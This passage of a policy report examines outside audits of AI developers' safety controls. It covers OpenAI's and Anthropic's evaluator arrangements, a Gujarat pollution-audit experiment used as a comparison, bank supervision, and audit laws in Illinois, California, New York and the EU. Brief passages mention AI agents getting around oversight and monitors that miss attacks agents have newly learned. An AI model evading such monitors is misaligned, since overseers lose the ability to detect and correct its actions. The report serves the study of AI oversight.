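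Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics argued that the November terms fell far short. In an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees help outside researchers by telling them what they are missing, which is hard when the company decides in advance whom the researchers can talk to. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

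Mowshowitz welcomed the four projects and the choice of organisations, but found that none offered anything close to employee-level access or would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, since its main readers are the company's researchers. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't assess whether the company's safety controls are adequate.

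Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can often approve the members of assessors' teams and that it offers each organisation different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but other critics made much the same points about access. Different terms are reasonable when the tasks differ, but they make it harder to tell whether an assessor left out a question because it was irrelevant or because OpenAI refused access.

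OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

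Apollo's terms improve on earlier ones because Apollo can at least tell readers that evidence is missing and why it matters. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, in the monitoring exercise that summer, METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. But the promise of employee-like access concerns what evaluators can look at, and OpenAI limited Apollo to agreed models, periods and questions. An employee assessing risk at OpenAI could presumably investigate a worrying result in another training run.

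The argument became sharper because OpenAI had recently dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason for their dismissal was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, a link OpenAI disputes. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

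Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified, and a company has to be able to act when someone leaks secrets. But whatever the reason, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after working with evaluators may become more careful about what they say. The Forum's letter calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation but does not ask for the same protection for employees who talk to them.

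### The two arrangements against the Forum's conditions

Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to meeting the Forum's conditions than OpenAI's November terms do, but Anthropic's terms for SecureBio would not meet the condition on editorial control.

| Forum's condition | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's November terms |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | No veto; METR controls its conclusions | Apollo controls its conclusions; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
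| Several evaluators | METR is one of three, and the only one with employee-level access | Four, on largely separate questions |
| Openness | Redactions in fixed categories, which METR can challenge publicly | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions; a board committee sees full reports |
| Protection from retaliation | METR's income comes from donors | Apollo and Goodfire could lose income in a dispute |
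| Access like that of privileged employees | Roughly that of the risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | Selected material, agreed questions and approved staff |

Neither arrangement does much to reveal disagreement between evaluators. When each organisation examines a different subject, there is no second opinion to compare with the first. METR and Apollo will both examine training at OpenAI, so their findings may overlap a little.

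METR's October proposal gives a similar ranking. METR's team at Anthropic can talk to staff much as colleagues do. At OpenAI, METR may choose its own experiments, but only within one training run, so it can't do the broad survey it had asked for.

### Who pays

METR takes no payment for its reviews and relies on donations. In its 2025 progress report, it told donors that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work. Anthropic pays Accenture. Infobae reports that OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire for their November assessments, while METR and Transluce work unpaid but may accept credits for computing or for using OpenAI's models. Such credits can be worth a lot, as free model use was in the Hugging Face investigation.

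OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This last rule, which the Forum's letter also requires, prevents the most direct kind of pressure. But it doesn't cover future contracts, so an assessor paid in full for a damning report may still wonder whether the company will hire it again.

A fee can pay for a larger review team, and a system that depends on charity would struggle to examine every developer regularly. The Forum's letter permits payment but bans other significant commercial business, which is harder for a consulting group like Accenture to avoid than for a small nonprofit.

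Refusing money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because the evaluator still needs access that only the developer can provide. METR works unpaid, and donors can replace the lost fees, but it still depends on OpenAI for the logs of OpenAI's monitor.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much such incentives matter comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year field experiment in the state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

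The experiment included 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, continued under the old system, and the others came under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the second group and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

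Under the old system, a large share of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors identified only about one violator in eight (7 / 59).

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so differences in honesty between auditors can't fully explain the result. Pollution from the plants under the new rules also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters reduced theirs.

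The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can change both the report and the company's behaviour. It can't show which reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced auditor assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Central payment might have achieved much less if nobody had checked the readings.

Several differences limit what the Gujarat result can show about AI. The auditors there measured a physical quantity against a legal limit, and another engineer could repeat the measurement cheaply. Reviewers of a safety control have no agreed limit for how many harmful actions a monitor may miss, and the monitor may have changed before a second team can test it. The law also required the plants to accept an audit even if they disliked the assigned auditor, whereas a developer that volunteers for a review can usually go without one.

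The bias probably takes a different form too. An auditor in Gujarat could write down a false number for a regulator who was unlikely to check it. METR publishes its work under its own name and would lose its reputation if it invented results. It has admitted to letting redactions pass and leaving out some unflattering claims, which is subtler than inventing results. It would therefore be wrong to apply the Gujarat percentages to AI reviews, or to infer from them that paid reviewers are lying.

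Some of the reforms could still work, such as having developers pay into a common fund while an independent body chooses the reviewers and sets their fees. Assigning reviewers at random would be difficult while only a few teams have the necessary skills, and a biology specialist can't replace someone who tests monitoring. Repeat measurements look more practical. A second team could rerun a random tenth of the first team's planted attacks on a saved copy of the monitor, or recount the sessions that reached the monitor. The first team would then have a reason to be accurate that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

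### Bank examiners and invited guests

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to notice dangerous risk-taking in time. Clubic reports that Anthropic acknowledges the parallel isn't perfect.

Like a resident bank examiner, a METR employee at Anthropic has the access to follow a problem over time and ask about things that no report mentions. The comparison is weaker on numbers and experience. Jacob Krell, who had called six people too few, also told Global Security Mag that bank examiners have decades of established procedure behind them. He proposed judging Anthropic by whether it adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

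The larger difference between bank examiners and METR is their authority. A regulator sends the examiners, and the bank can't choose them or ask them to leave. If they find a serious weakness, the regulator can order the bank to correct it. Anthropic chose and invited METR, which can recommend a repair but can't require one.

The difference in who pays matters less than it seems, because a company can fund a tough review of itself provided it doesn't control who receives the money. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its funding from fees it charges those banks. A bank that objects to a finding can't withhold the fee or give the work to a more agreeable examiner.

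METR is freer to publish than a bank examiner, because American regulators keep their examination reports and ratings of individual banks confidential. But those regulators don't need publicity, since they can force a bank to act on a confidential finding. METR puts pressure on Anthropic mainly by publishing, so each redaction may weaken its influence over the company as well as the public's understanding.

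Bank examiners have legal powers but still sometimes fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision found that its staff had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make sure the bank fixed them quickly.

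## What laws and voluntary agreements require

As of December 2026, no US law yet required AI developers to undergo outside audits of their safety controls. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California has passed rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Six companies have promised the White House to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The European Commission can already demand that developers provide information and access to their models.

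### Obtaining an audit and giving access

A developer meets a duty to obtain an audit by hiring a suitable auditor and receiving a report. A duty to give access covers what the developer must let the auditor see.

Suppose an auditor wants to compare the number of coding-agent sessions a company launched with the number its monitor received. If the law requires only that the company obtain an audit, the company can withhold the launch records, and the auditor can still write a report based on the company's own coverage figure. Withholding the records is illegal if the law also requires the company to give access to them. The law can also require access without requiring an audit. For example, if a regulator may inspect a company but doesn't have to, years might pass without an inspection.

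### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) imposes both duties. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audit duty covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets these criteria, whichever is later.

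The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the system that produced so many false readings. Under the Act, payment can't depend on the results, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest". A shareholder in the developer would presumably be excluded, but a consulting firm that runs a joint business group with the developer is harder to classify. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture runs such a group with Anthropic.

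The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Logs of agent sessions would probably count as materials. The auditor's right to interview staff or plant attacks on a live monitor is more doubtful, because the Act doesn't mention either.

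The Act also does not expressly require the auditor to test any control. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. An auditor trained on the PCAOB's rules could argue that such an assessment requires tests of how the controls operate. However, the Act's only example of an internal control is appointing senior staff with the authority to carry out the required measures, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this part as an assessment of internal controls for compliance. On that narrower reading, an auditor could examine who is responsible for monitoring without finding out whether the monitor works.

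The larger limit is that the auditor judges compliance with a framework the developer writes for itself. From 2028, the framework has to describe how the developer manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Act doesn't set a minimum for monitoring coverage or detection, so a company that promises to monitor half of its agents' activity, and does, has complied. A vague framework can also reduce the auditor's access, since a company that never promised a level of coverage can argue that its session logs aren't necessary for checking compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes the Act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, but a company verified as compliant could still have inadequate controls.

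The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* did less than this for most of its redactions. The auditor's report must also explain the methods used and the information reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor ran any tests. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the Act gives them no clear right to the full report.

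The Act also limits what a developer can safely write in a questionnaire, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A developer could therefore be penalized for a deliberate lie about monitoring, but probably not for an honest mistake by an employee who didn't know about a fault. Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The attorney general could seek a penalty if a developer failed to obtain the audit, but the list of violations doesn't separately mention refusing the auditor access.

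### California

California has regulated auditors before requiring audits. The governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. They can charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on their findings.

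Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for outside assessments in his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the law expressly does not require any developer to hire an organisation to do these assessments or undergo an audit, and it gives auditors no right of access. A developer might hire one anyway, because a court can consider an audit under the state's standards when someone sues over harm from an AI system, though the audit would not settle the case.

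The second law, AB 1405, applies to a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state (statute reproduced in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An audit is covered if it assesses controls, processes or systems that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. This may include a voluntary test of monitoring if the monitoring is part of a safety framework that California law requires the developer to follow.

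Registered auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, was responsible for what is being audited. Applicants for registration submit a description of their services and methods, not exam results, so registration doesn't prove skill.

The most useful rule for an adequacy review requires the auditor's report to disclose anything within the agreed scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. The rule doesn't force a company to hand over its logs, but the auditor can't leave their absence out of the report. However, the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it.

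### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first draft would have required large developers to hire outside auditors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that lawmakers left this requirement out of the final version, and that California's frontier law also omits audits, although the state's policy working group had recommended them. Large developers in New York, defined by nearly the same computing and revenue thresholds as in Illinois, must describe in detail how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and a written document is enough to meet this duty.

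Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' similar laws amount to a de facto national standard. That may be true of the requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but only Illinois requires audits.

A July bill in the New York State Assembly (2026) would add annual verification to the RAISE Act and improve on the Illinois design. The verifier would check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements conflicted with the findings. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary, and state officials could inspect the unredacted report. The regulator would have to specify by July 2028 how much access developers must give, and from 2029 developers could use only verifiers the regulator had accredited. The Assembly referred the bill to its science and technology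 committee. If the bill does not pass by the end of the year, when the legislative session ends, it will have to start again.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. NPR reports that the Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice do commit to having qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched early and failed to appoint anyone suitable. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in July 2025. The commitment covers tests of the model, so a company could fulfil it without having an evaluator examine the monitor that watches the company's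 own agents.

The Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and information from a developer, and it issued binding requests of this kind in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers over these models began. These requests work like questionnaires, but a developer that ignores one, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

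If the information is insufficient to assess compliance, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. Developers must give this access, but the article doesn't require them to obtain regular audits. It covers the model and doesn't mention staff interviews or tests of internal monitoring.

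### The White House Accord and Congress

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. The accord is voluntary and, as Tom's Guide points out, the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can examine and publish. A signatory could probably keep its promise with a document review.

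Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, and to supply code, training data and model weights on request. The government would do or arrange the testing, so developers would not choose their own auditor. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by the end of the congressional term on 3 January 2027.

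| Instrument | Who must undergo review | Reviewer | Access | Must the reviewer test controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Auditor hired by the developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Not expressly |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Nobody | State-designated organisation, if hired | Left to the contract | No |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Nobody | Registered auditor, if hired | Left to the contract; the report must state material gaps | No |
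| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nobody | None required | None required | No |
| New York Assembly bill | Large frontier developers | Verifier hired by the developer, with accreditation from 2029 | Necessary materials, then a level set by the regulator | Would depend on the regulations |
| EU AI Act | Developers the Commission investigates | The Commission or its experts | Information, and the model itself | It may test the model |
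| EU code of practice | Signatories, with exceptions | Independent evaluators | "Appropriate" access | Tests of the model |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, by promise | Outside auditor or evaluator | Largely up to the company | No |

### The dispute over mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that a company can withdraw voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A mandate also covers developers that would never volunteer, although the revenue threshold in Illinois could exclude a small company with a dangerous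 model.

Opponents of early mandates can argue that evaluation methods are still immature. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. If a law required monitors to catch 99% of a fixed set of planted attacks, developers could train their monitors on those attacks, and the monitors might still meet the requirement long after agents had learned other attacks.

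The state laws avoid this mistake by referring to outside standards, which professionals can update without a new vote. But no generally accepted standard exists for judging whether a monitor catches a misbehaving agent. An auditor under pressure to finish may therefore check what existing standards cover well, such as whether a policy exists and the right manager approved it. In Illinois, the risk that auditors will not test at all is greater than the risk that the law will require a bad test for years.

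The other objection is that there may be too few auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has promoted laws like SB 813, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. If ten developers each needed a team as large as Apollo's at OpenAI, six people for four months, every year, the work would take 240 person-months a year, or 20 people working full time. Finding 20 people would be possible, but they would need experience in both security and frontier AI, and the companies being audited want to hire the same people.

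Strict independence rules reduce the supply of qualified reviewers further. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably had contact with the developers during their careers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with developers' employees. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might leave the work to large accounting firms, which have long experience with independence rules but less experience testing AI agents.

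Lawmakers have made allowances for these problems. Illinois moved its start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified what qualifications auditors need and how secrets are protected after Anthropic and others raised concerns, The X Radio reports. The New York bill would let developers choose any financially independent verifier until accreditation begins. A delayed mandate also gives auditors a reason to hire and train people, because they can expect customers. Without a mandate, the shortage of auditors could last indefinitely.

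The objection that methods are immature applies much more strongly to prescribed tests than to a duty to give access. Even without an agreed way to measure detection, lawmakers could require a company to show its session counts, let auditors speak to staff in private, and disclose which systems the auditors could not examine. They could also require the company to keep the records. The Illinois Act requires developers to keep audit reports and the information they redact, but not the logs an auditor would use to measure coverage.
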